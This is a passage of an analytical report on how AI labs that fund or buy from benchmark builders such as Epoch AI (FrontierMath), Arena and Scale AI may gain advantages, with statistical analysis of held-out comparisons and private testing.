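OpenAI went on to commission the harder problems that became Tier 4, and Epoch held back a larger share of them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in early 2026 OpenAI had all 290 private problems in the first three tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4 it had 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions, and Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. OpenAI therefore lacked 18% of the solutions in the older tiers and 42% in Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the held-out problems did not differ significantly from its scores on the others.

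Disclosure has improved as well. Epoch AI now states on the benchmark's main page that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict of interest statement. It has also committed to disclosing any sponsorship or data access agreement with industry.

Epoch's work for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how a lab can pay for a test on better terms. xAI paid Epoch to evaluate its Grok 4 model in July 2025 and provided computing credits. Epoch signed no nondisclosure agreement and kept full editorial control. Readers could see that xAI had paid, and Epoch still published a poor Tier 4 score of 2%. That score may understate the model's ability, because connection errors affected eight of the 48 problems and generally counted as failures.

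OpenAI is still a client of Epoch. Epoch's client list includes a 2026 entry for an OpenAI "FrontierMath Data Audit", presumably the review that led to the corrections in June. If so, OpenAI paid to fix errors in a test used to evaluate its own models. Somebody had to pay for the corrections, and OpenAI's payment doesn't make them suspect, but decisions about which problems to repair or remove can change scores. The entry doesn't include the price or the terms.

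### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch changed the arrangement more thoroughly for its next benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems. In December 2025 Schmidt Sciences gave Epoch a grant for a pilot, and Epoch owns the benchmark outright. The benchmark began with 14 unsolved problems and had 50 by the end of July 2026.

The problems are public, and Epoch sells access to the verifiers that check proposed solutions. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. A computer can check such a grid almost instantly, but nobody had found one when Epoch added the problem. Other problems need much more elaborate verifiers.

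When Epoch AI announced the pilot in *FrontierMath*, it promised to offer access for a fee "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". Epoch charges partly because each solution uses up a problem. If a verifier accepts a buyer's solution, the buyer must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem, and the three then share the right to publish the solution. Contributors may still work on their own problems.

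OpenAI was the only buyer when the full benchmark launched in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Epoch AI still listed no other buyer in late November. The table compares this arrangement with the original contract.

| Term | Original FrontierMath contract | FrontierMath: Open Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Main funding at the start | OpenAI, after a pilot that Friedman funded | Grant from Schmidt Sciences |
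| Owner | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| Problems | Secret, apart from a few samples | Public |
| What OpenAI receives | All the problems and most of the solutions | Access to the verifiers |
| Access for other labs | Only with OpenAI's written permission | Any lab that pays |
| Naming OpenAI | Only with OpenAI's permission | Epoch names it as the only buyer |
| Protection against training on answers | Verbal promise | No known answers when a problem enters the benchmark |
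| Testing by Epoch | Free to test any model and publish the score | Tests leading models itself and records solutions |
| Reporting by OpenAI | No duty in the terms Epoch disclosed | Must report any solution that a verifier accepts |

The most useful change is that the problems are unsolved, so Epoch has no solutions to give OpenAI. Under the original contract, readers had to trust OpenAI not to misuse the answers. A lab that solves one of these problems has produced new mathematics, which other mathematicians can check.

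Labs that don't pay can still read the problems, try to solve them and email their solutions to Epoch, which will try to check them promptly. Epoch itself also tests the main models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with four attempts at each problem. In August 2026 Epoch provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and the company's Claude model. Anthropic had not bought access to the verifiers, but it hardly needed them for that problem because the definition is enough to check the answer. For problems with complicated verifiers, buyers can test as many attempts as they like, privately and without waiting for Epoch.

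The published terms require buyers to report their successes and don't mention failures. If OpenAI solved one problem after thousands of attempts, readers would learn of the solution but not necessarily of the attempts. Epoch stopped showing failed AI attempts on its own site in June 2026. Missing failures matter less than they would on an ordinary benchmark, because Epoch doesn't publish percentage scores for individual models here and a correct solution is valuable however many tries it took. They would still matter to anyone judging how reliable a model is.

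Epoch also has to decide who deserves credit, which gives it more discretion than it had when it only counted correct answers. In August 2026 it credited humans with solving a long-standing problem about symmetries because the mathematicians, who had worked with AI, couldn't clearly separate the AI's ideas from their own. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases and changed the status of several problems. Both decisions seem sensible, and Epoch explained them publicly. But Epoch has a lab as a paying customer, and labs care a great deal about this kind of credit.

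Epoch's promise of equal access has barely been tested in practice, because only OpenAI has bought access to the verifiers. Epoch is free to sell to OpenAI's competitors, which it could not do with the original problems without OpenAI's agreement. For now, all the income from the verifiers comes from a company whose models the benchmark tests, although the Schmidt grant means that Epoch did not need OpenAI's money to start.

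## How a company that pays can gain an advantage on a test

A sponsor or customer can do better on a test without anyone falsifying a score. It may get early access to the test, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. It may also influence what the test measures, choose the settings its model runs on, or try many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. And a test's builder or operator who hopes for another contract may favour the company without being asked.

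Much of the public evidence is about Arena, the ranking platform formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Its users type a question, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Researchers can study Arena closely because it publishes its rules and some of its data, so the amount of evidence about it doesn't mean it is worse than other operators.

### Influence over what the test measures

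Someone has to decide which skills a test covers and how much each one counts. Suppose Model A scores 90 on coding and 70 on medicine, and Model B scores the reverse. If coding makes up 60% of the total and medicine 40%, A wins by 82 to 78. If those weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. A sponsor that can influence the weights could therefore choose the winner, even though every answer was marked correctly.

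Arena also ranks AI agents using signals from real work sessions, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two changes to that scoring in autumn 2026. The steerability signal used to measure only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that got things right the first time earned no credit. On 30 September Arena began judging every turn it could assess, explaining that the newest frontier models needed fewer corrections and that the old score had missed this advantage. Twelve days later it made a similar change to its measure of how reliably models use a computer's command line, and many models' scores changed.

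Both changes look like improvements. They also tend to help the newest models from large labs. Some of these labs pay Arena, and Arena addressed its explanations to "the community and our customers". Nothing suggests that a customer asked for either change. Arena gave its reasons and promised recalculated scores for earlier periods, which would let outsiders see who gained. The changelog does not record who proposed the changes, which readers would need to know to rule out a customer's influence.

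### Early sight of the questions

Arena has no fixed question set to leak, because its users keep writing new questions. But many users ask for similar things, so a lab can learn from old questions what the next ones will be like. A lab that runs its models on its own servers receives every question that Arena sends to them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could often request only 20% of the data involving their own models.

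A company that enters more versions of a model collects more prompts. When the researchers entered three versions instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

To test how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained models on a fixed budget and varied the share of training material that came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks showed little benefit. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not measure how Arena's users would vote. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard scores correlate very closely with Arena's rankings. However, that correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The training probably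 helps on Arena too, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

An outsider could look for this advantage by comparing a model's Arena result with its result on new questions from a different group of users. A model that had learned patterns specific to Arena should do noticeably better there than on the new questions.

### Favourable settings

A lab can raise a model's score by using more computing, as OpenAI did for o3's best FrontierMath score. It can also use a better harness or a system prompt suited to the test, meaning standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. Even when an outside operator runs the test, a lab can ask for the settings it knows work best.

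Arena's rules on system prompts have changed more than once. In 2025 a lab could recommend a system prompt. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, in the version of 30 April 2026, let the lab choose the prompt. The sentence allowing this is missing from Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version that appears to be newer. A prompt asking for friendly, neatly formatted answers might win votes, but a customer who later bought the model without that prompt would get a slightly different product. The rule applied to every lab, so any lab that worked on its prompt could benefit, whether or not it paid Arena.

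Readers can spot favourable settings if the operator publishes them. Arena's changelog often includes a model's reasoning effort, and lists Claude Opus 5 separately at "High" and "Max". In July 2026, Arena added GPT-5.6 Sol to a coding leaderboard with OpenAI's own Codex harness, and three weeks later it added the model without that label. Separate entries help readers see how much of a score comes from the model. Publishing the cost of each run would also help, because a lab can afford settings that most of its customers would never pay for.

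### Private testing on Arena

Arena converts its users' votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for estimating strength from pairwise contests. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the usual version of the scale gives

**Probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))**

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A 20-point lead raises the stronger model's chance of winning to about 53%, and a 100-point lead raises it to 64%. A few points make very little difference to somebody choosing a model, but they can move a model several places in the ranking because the leading models are close together.

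The method assumes that each rating comes from an unbiased sample of contests. Private testing can break that assumption. A lab enters several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, Arena tells the lab how each one did, and the lab publishes only the version with the best score.

Singh and colleagues brought this practice to wide attention in April 2025. They assembled records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To count the private versions, they collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and recorded the anonymous models' answers about their identity. They attributed ten private versions to Google, none to academic labs, and 27 to Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 when Arena's separate image leaderboard was included.

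Models can misidentify their developers, so the method isn't perfect. But LMArena disputed many of the paper's figures and not the count of 27. The abstract of the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* also keeps the number, though it refers to "one provider" instead of naming Meta.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a lab whose models Arena ranks, so they had their own interest in the rankings. The researchers began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer contests than they had expected. They disclosed both facts in the paper.

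The researchers also tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they entered two copies of a small Cohere model without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. They then entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

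LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a lab that can discard the copy that scored 1,052 and publish the one that scored 1,069 benefits from the noise.

LMArena had a better case on access. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many as it had capacity for, and that large labs submitted more because they developed more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025. Still, the policy did not say that every lab could test several versions at once, and LMArena promised to say so in future. The researchers say they learned of the practice only by asking, so a policy open to every lab could still mostly help the ones that knew how to use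 it.

### How much the best of several attempts gains

The size of the advantage depends on how noisy the scores are. Suppose a lab tests several versions that are equally good, so that their scores differ only by chance. If the chance errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, about two-thirds of the scores will fall within 10 points of the true rating. The average error of any one version is zero, but the average error of the highest score is not:

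**Expected excess = standard deviation × expected maximum of N standard normal draws**

The multiplier is 1.54 for ten versions and 2.00 for 27. A lab that publishes the best of ten should therefore score about 15 points too high on average, and a lab that publishes the best of 27 about 20 points.

| Equal versions tested | Expected excess if standard deviation is 5 | Expected excess if standard deviation is 10 |
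|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 3 points | 6 points |
| 3 | 4 points | 8 points |
| 10 | 8 points | 15 points |
| 27 | 10 points | 20 points |
| 50 | 11 points | 22 points |

The first few attempts bring most of the gain. In the noisier case, going from one version to ten adds 15 points, and going from ten to 50 adds seven more. A limit on private versions would have to be very low to remove the advantage.

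The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and equally large, and that the lab chooses by Arena score alone. It also assumes that the published rating is the one from the private test, with no new votes added. More votes reduce the noise, but it takes four times as many to halve its standard deviation.

Cohere's experiment implies a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which is about two standard deviations if those were the usual 95% intervals. LMArena's own simulation found a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which implies a standard deviation of about 5. The number of votes could explain most of the difference between these two figures.

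The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger gains, but the paper is inconsistent, reporting about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. If the versions were equally good, those gains would require noise with standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, far more than Arena's ratings showed. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical reply, LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread and that their choice determined the result. Singh and colleagues say they generated sample contests and fitted ratings to them. Either way, 100 points is not a credible estimate of what a lab gains from luck alone.

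LMArena's note also distinguishes luck from real differences between versions. If a lab tests 27 versions and one really is better, choosing it is good product development, and helping labs do so is part of a benchmark's purpose. In practice, luck and real differences both affect the scores. Suppose the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, and so does the noise in measuring them. The highest-scoring of 27 versions would then have an expected lead of about 28 points over the average version, half of it real and half luck.

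The real part of the gain is an improvement at pleasing Arena's voters, which may not carry over to other uses. A competitor that entered only one version would fall behind on the leaderboard even if its model was no worse for most purposes.

### What Arena changed

Besides choosing among its private versions, Meta listed a model on Arena at the Llama 4 launch that differed from the one people could download. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "customized" for human preference. The tuning gave the listed version an advantage that readers would have wrongly credited to the public model. Arena added the downloadable model to the ranking, published more than 2,000 of the contests and promised to tighten its policy.

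LMArena introduced new rules on 27 May 2025, about a month after *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared. It stated openly that labs could test multiple versions before release. If a lab had tested more than ten in parallel, LMArena would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. It also promised to list retired models publicly and to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard so that others could reproduce it.

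New votes are a good remedy, since luck in the private test has no effect on what users choose later. How well they work depends on what Arena does with the old votes. Suppose a score is 10 points too high after 3,000 private votes. If Arena averages in 2,000 new ones, the score will still be about 6 points too high when Arena removes the label. If it discards the old votes, the expected error falls to zero. Arena does not state in its published rules which it does. It can leave out old votes, since in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on several leaderboards using only votes from that month onwards.

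Arena's April 2026 rules are stricter in some ways. If a model collected votes before its release, Arena now marks its score as preliminary, even if the lab tested only one version. The rules also directly address what Meta did. A lab that wants its model ranked shortly before release must confirm in writing that the public model will be identical, and Arena removes the score if it finds a difference.

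But under the April rules, Arena no longer specifies how many new votes are enough. It also commits to releasing only "a fraction" of its data, no longer all the votes, though it may still release them all. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and to cap the number of versions a lab can test, suggesting a limit of three at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. It still gives private results only to the lab and lets labs test as many versions as the system can handle.

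Arena could settle much of the argument by publishing a short table that shows, for each model, how many versions the lab had tested, the private score, and the score from new votes alone. If the bias is as small as Arena believes, the two scores should be close.

### When the ranking company sells to the labs

Arena had no revenue when Meta tested its 27 versions, so payments from labs do not explain the private testing. According to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, Arena became a company in April 2025 and launched its first paid product that September. Before then, it needed the labs' models, many of which it could offer to users free of charge. In-kind support and Arena's wish to have the newest models gave large labs a strong position before any of them became customers.

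Arena's paid service, AI Evaluations, sells labs and other businesses detailed analysis of how models perform with its users. Pulse 2.0's *LMArena* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations. Annualised revenue, which projects recent income over a full year, reached $30 million in December 2025. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that it had passed $100 million by late June. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, acknowledged that customers pay for what they use, so the income is less secure than a subscription. In his announcement, *$100M in eight months*, he thanked users for votes that help to sustain "a free and independent platform".

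*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena was valued at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round, and existing investor Andreessen Horowitz also took part. Some of these firms own shares in labs that Arena ranks. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led one of Anthropic's funding rounds in 2025. There is no sign that either has tried to influence a ranking, and their interests conflict because they invested in competing labs. Arena's readers should still know about these secondary interests.

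The way customers pay matters more because, according to the research firm Sacra, Arena's revenue grows with the number of evaluations, contests, votes and prompts that a customer uses. Arena therefore probably earns more from a lab that tests 27 versions than from one that tests three. Arena doesn't specify in its public rules which private tests are free, so the size of its incentive to allow more tests is unclear. But the strict cap on private versions that critics wanted could now cost Arena money in a way it couldn't have in early 2025.

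Other rankings have the same problem. Design Arena, a ranking for design work, sells labs private evaluations, preference data and benchmark results timed for launch day. Sacra's *Design Arena* describes a company of about ten people that gets most of its income from a few large customers. Losing one lab could badly hurt a company like that, and everyone working there would know which lab had left.

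### Companies that sell training data and publish benchmarks

Angelopoulos says Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Scale AI, Surge and Mercor. Those firms hire people to write and judge examples that labs use to train their models, and some also publish benchmarks. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* says that public benchmarks help Surge and Mercor sell their other services. If every model does badly on a benchmark, the result is good advertising for a company that sells data to improve those models.

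Scale AI is the clearest case. It runs a set of rankings called SEAL, with secret questions and expert judges, and it helped create Humanity's Last Exam. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) noted that Scale listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models. Maini himself worked for DatologyAI, a company in a neighbouring part of the training-data business.

Bansal and Maini worry that a paying company could gain an advantage even without deliberate favours. A supplier might use similar questions in the training data it sells and in its tests, or the same experts might write training examples and later judge the models' answers. A model trained on an expert's examples would tend to write the way that expert likes, and could win without being more useful to anyone else.

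The researchers tested the second idea with AI models standing in for the experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a smaller model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, then had both copies answer 805 new questions. The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers won 50.7% of the comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, but 39.1% when Claude was. Those results put it 7 rating points ahead of the other copy under GPT-4o and 81 points behind under Claude.

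So the choice of judge can change the ranking even if everybody acts in good faith. The experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be with human experts, because AI models are known to prefer answers that resemble their own. It also had no neutral judge, so it can't show how much of the difference came from each judge's bias. The two researchers say they did not see this effect in the actual SEAL rankings.

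In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, reportedly without voting rights, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's work on advanced AI. Scale now had a part-owner whose models competed in its tests. By Thompson's criteria this is a severe conflict of interest, because the sum is very large and the relationship will last for years.

Other labs kept using Scale's benchmarks. Scale released SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, in September 2025, and OpenAI recommended it a few months later as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Part of that test is public and computers mark the answers, so OpenAI could check much of it independently. A secret test judged by Scale's own experts would require much more trust. An outside group could check such a test by having judges who had never worked on training data mark a sample of the same answers, without knowing which lab's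 model had written them.

### The hope of the next contract

A company can benefit from a builder's hopes without paying for anything improper or even knowing it has benefited. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to accept an ambiguous answer or repeat a crashed run. Suppose one model gives 20 doubtful answers on a 300-question test. A builder who accepts 15 of them instead of 10 raises the score by 1.7 percentage points, and could defend each decision.

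This is the hardest route for outsiders to detect, because there may be no instruction, no payment tied to the result and no intention to cheat. The strongest reason to suspect bias would be if doubtful decisions consistently favoured the largest customers, and markers who didn't know whose answers they were reading decided differently. To check for this, readers would need a record of the decisions and some idea of how much of the builder's income came from each lab. Rules written before the test begins would leave fewer such decisions to make.

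### Would a paying customer want a biased ranking?

Companies that sell to those they rank have a serious defence. Their customers pay for a ranking that people believe, so selling first place would destroy their own product. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) gives the example of a lab offering a nine-figure sum to top the ranking, which would wreck the business if it accepted.

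This defence is convincing against the charge of selling a ranking outright. Arena's rivals and users would notice if a plainly weak model took first place, and too many people inside the company would know why. The defence also fits the private part of Arena's business. A lab choosing between two versions of its own model needs accurate results, because flattering ones would lead it to release the wrong version.

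A lab already knows how good its model is and wants the public ranking to make other people think well of the model. The lab therefore gains from a credible ranking that rates its model slightly too high. Users would struggle to notice an extra 10 or 20 points, which barely change how often a model wins, but labs care about gaps of that size. Bansal and Maini found people publicly celebrating leads of 5 to 20 points.

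The argument that reputation keeps a testing company honest is also weaker when several customers benefit from the same rule. Unlimited private testing helps every lab with many versions to test, so the large labs have no reason to complain about one another. It hurts mainly academic groups and small developers, who pay the testing company little or nothing. Credit rating agencies also argued that their reputations would keep them honest.

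Arena's conduct after *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the defence some support. Arena changed its rules within about a month and later made some of them stricter, so criticism evidently mattered to it. But it kept the unlimited private tests and the private results, which are valuable to labs. The public record fits two explanations. Arena may protect its credibility until doing so becomes expensive, or it may sincerely think, as it has argued from the start, that private testing is useful and the bias negligible.

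The dispute did not stop Arena from growing. Its revenue afterward went from nothing to over $100 million a year, and its valuation rose about fivefold from $600 million in May 2025. Customers may have been satisfied with the new rules, or they may not have cared much about the old ones. They also had few similar alternatives, since Yupp, a startup that let users compare models in a similar way, closed in March 2026.

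Scale's customers reacted more sharply to the Meta deal. Google, reportedly its largest customer, planned to take its work elsewhere because Scale's staff saw material that could reveal Google's research to a competitor. So labs will leave a supplier whose loyalties worry them when their own secrets are at risk, but nobody in that market has a comparable reason to protect people who read leaderboards.

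## Keeping questions from the sponsor, and what that can prove

A lab can pay for a benchmark without receiving all of it. If the builder withholds some of the questions or solutions, readers can compare the sponsor's model's performance on the part the sponsor has with its performance on the rest. Epoch AI has published this comparison for several OpenAI models on FrontierMath. The ARC Prize Foundation does not give its sponsors any of its secret questions.

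### How the comparison works

The builder splits the questions into two parts, ideally at random, gives one part to the sponsor, and tests the sponsor's model on both. A model that has learned answers from the sponsor's part should do better on that part than on the other.

Some gap will almost always appear by luck. The standard error measures how large a lucky gap tends to be:

**Standard error of the gap = √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))**

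Here p is the share of all questions the model solved, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions in the two parts. Researchers usually treat a gap of less than about two standard errors as compatible with luck.

Comparing scores on the lab's questions with scores on the withheld ones can reveal that a model has memorised answers, but not that the lab used its questions to choose between training methods, as critics of the FrontierMath deal feared. Improvements from better training methods carry over to the withheld questions, so both scores rise together.

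### Romer's objection

In January 2025 Epoch promised to withhold 50 solutions from OpenAI while giving it the problem statements. The economist Paul Romer thought this protected almost nothing. He argued that if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the problems, OpenAI could hire others to do the same, or pay the original writers for their solutions. He compared OpenAI to a rich pupil who sees the exam questions in advance and gets plenty of help preparing answers.

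He was right about the money. At the $300 to $1,000 that Epoch reportedly paid per problem, 50 solutions would cost $15,000 to $50,000, and OpenAI could easily afford several times that. But withholding solutions does prevent accidents, because no file of answers can slip into the training data and nobody at OpenAI can check a model's answers against a key without first commissioning one. A cheat would have to hire outside mathematicians for an obviously improper purpose, and any of them might reveal it. The arrangement therefore gives decent protection against carelessness but would do very little to stop a determined cheat.

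Epoch had also caused confusion by describing a hold-out set as "unseen-by-OpenAI" in its reply to the LessWrong complaint *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. It clarified only later that OpenAI would receive the problem statements.

Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch test o3 independently, but Epoch published its own, much lower score in April 2025. The clarification Romer was criticising had stated that Epoch was free to test any model. His reasoning has held up better. He argued that a technology company can profit from a false claim if it takes the market before the claim is disproved. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's December score was false, but readers waited four months for an independent one.

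In Tier 4, Epoch answered the main objection by withholding the statements of 20 problems as well as their solutions. But a statement stays secret only until the first test of a model that runs on a lab's computers, because the question has to be sent there. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes testing GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the 20 withheld statements had passed through OpenAI's systems before Epoch tested GPT-5.4 on them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI kept them. For data security, Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's computers, which was possible because anyone can download that model.

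### What Epoch's figures show

The table gives Epoch's published results for OpenAI's models, with percentages converted back into whole numbers of problems where necessary. A positive gap means the model did better on the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions.

| Model and tier | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch withholds the solutions | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | +10 points |
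| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 points |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 points |
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, solved in either of two runs | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 points |

On Tiers 1–3 the standard error is 7.6 points, so GPT-5.4 Pro's gap is 1.3 to 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, nearly one time in five. Epoch AI correctly reported that the gap was not statistically significant.

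That is much weaker than showing that OpenAI gained nothing. A comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 21 points. If having the solutions had given OpenAI a ten-point advantage, Epoch would have missed it about three times in four. Ten points on 237 of the 290 problems would add about eight points to the overall score, and labs care about much smaller leads. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro set a record by solving one more problem than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

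The figures do rule out wholesale memorisation. If GPT-5.4 Pro had memorised half of the 237 solutions OpenAI held and solved the rest of those problems at the rate it managed on the 53 whose solutions were withheld, it would have scored about 71% on those 237 problems, far above the actual 52%. If it had memorised a quarter of them, it would have scored about 56%, which these data can't exclude. The comparison also measures only the benefit of having the solutions, because OpenAI had the statements for all 290 problems. If OpenAI had done what Romer feared and bought its own solutions to the other 53, the gap could have disappeared.

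Splitting the 290 problems evenly would help only modestly, lowering the smallest detectable gap from 21 points to about 16. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point advantage, Epoch would need nearly 400 problems in each part, which together is more than twice FrontierMath's current total. Few benchmark builders could pay for that many. It would be cheaper to treat the score on the withheld part as the main result. GPT-5.4 Pro's main result would then be 42%, plus or minus about 13 points, instead of 50%.

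On Tier 4, the gap is the opposite of what we would expect if OpenAI's access had helped. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives the probability that chance alone would split the solved problems at least this unevenly between the two parts. That probability is about 0.07 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 0.03 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch fairly described the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting", but with so few problems, a true advantage would have to be around 40 points to show up reliably.

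### When one part is easier

Having the answers shouldn't make a model worse, so apart from luck, the most likely explanation for the Tier 4 results is that the 20 withheld problems are easier for AI models. The three models' results aren't independent evidence of this, because the models took the same test and solved many of the same problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 Tier 4 problems that any model had solved before.

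A difference in difficulty between the two sets of problems can hide a real advantage. If a model as capable as GPT-5.4 Pro, from a lab with no access, scored 15% on the 28 problems OpenAI had and 55% on the other 20, then GPT-5.4 Pro's 25% on those 28 would include a ten-point advantage from access, even though it scored 30 points lower on them than on the other 20.

The reverse may have happened on Tiers 1–3. Epoch was still finalising the hold-out set in January 2025, so it was probably not a random draw from the finished benchmark. If the withheld problems were ten points harder, OpenAI's apparent advantage would disappear.

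Competitors' models offer a good check. Google has neither part of the private test, so any gap between its models' scores on the two parts should come from difficulty and luck. Subtracting Google's gap from OpenAI's would remove much of the effect of difficulty. In its October 2025 round, Epoch tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy alongside GPT-5 Pro, but gave separate scores for the two parts only for GPT-5 Pro. Publishing them for every model would add almost nothing to the cost of testing.

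These comparisons all used the original FrontierMath, before Epoch corrected it in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* states that OpenAI has exclusive access to "a subset" of the benchmark but doesn't give the number of problems or solutions. To repeat the comparisons on later models, readers need that number and separate scores for that subset and for the rest.

The errors in the old answer key could provide a sharper test than the split. Where the key was wrong, a model lost the point for solving the problem correctly but would have earned it by repeating an answer learned from the key. In a related case, several models correctly answered a public problem as it was written, which was not the question Epoch had meant to ask. If OpenAI's models had reproduced faulty answers from the key much more often than Google's did, that would be strong evidence of exposure, even from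 a handful of problems. The comparison with Google is essential because a model that has never seen the key can make the same mistake as a problem's author. Epoch's changelog for the new version gives the numbers of corrected and removed problems but doesn't report this comparison.

### Promises, reruns and fresh questions

OpenAI only promised verbally not to train on FrontierMath. A written clause would give the benchmark's builder something to enforce. The contract should also state whether the lab may use the test to choose between methods or to commission similar practice problems, and it should limit who inside the company sees the questions and how long they keep them. However, a builder can rarely detect a breach of any of these terms.

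Independent reruns on released models can catch a different problem, a product that doesn't match the announcement, as happened with o3. A rerun doesn't remove an advantage the model gained in training, because the released version has it too. The results also come late if the tester has to wait for the release. Epoch could avoid that delay with GPT-5.4 only because OpenAI agreed to give it early access.

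A builder can avoid most of these difficulties by writing questions after the lab has finished its model. First Proof comes close to this. Its third round tested five systems between 2 and 5 October 2026, giving each 24 hours without human help. Referees graded the anonymised answers on 8 and 9 October, and First Proof (2026) published the problems, human solutions, AI answers, referee reports, costs and system logs on 14 October. The questions had to stay secret only briefly, and afterwards anyone could check both the test and the marking.

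With ten problems, though, such a test can distinguish only systems that differ greatly in ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, while ProofCouncil, a system built on the same model, solved nine for $1,888. That difference could easily be luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the gap between Astra and the entrant built on Moonshot's Kimi K3, which solved none.

New questions can still overlap with old work. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that every earlier model had failed, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. FrontierMath Erdős uses unsolved problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that they can't guarantee the ideas behind a solution were absent from the training data.

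Equal access deals with the advantage that a held-out comparison can't detect. If OpenAI and Google may both practise on the same problems, neither gains on the other by doing so. Both may score higher than they would on unfamiliar questions, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores. Selling access to everyone at the same price, as Epoch does with its Open Problems verifiers, makes access equal only among labs that choose to pay. Withholding the private questions from everyone costs the labs nothing, but the builder must then find sponsors who will pay without seeing the questions.

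### The ARC Prize's rules

The ARC Prize Foundation has found such sponsors. Its latest test uses simple games instead of the visual puzzles on which it scored o3. When ARC Prize launched its verification programme, it announced that five AI labs were funding the development of those games and had all accepted its standard testing policy. That policy gives donors no privileged access to the private tasks and no say over methods or publication dates.

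The second version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, has 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each, according to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*. One set is public, one "semi-private" and one private. The designers calibrated the three sets to make their scores comparable, a step that FrontierMath's split seems to lack.

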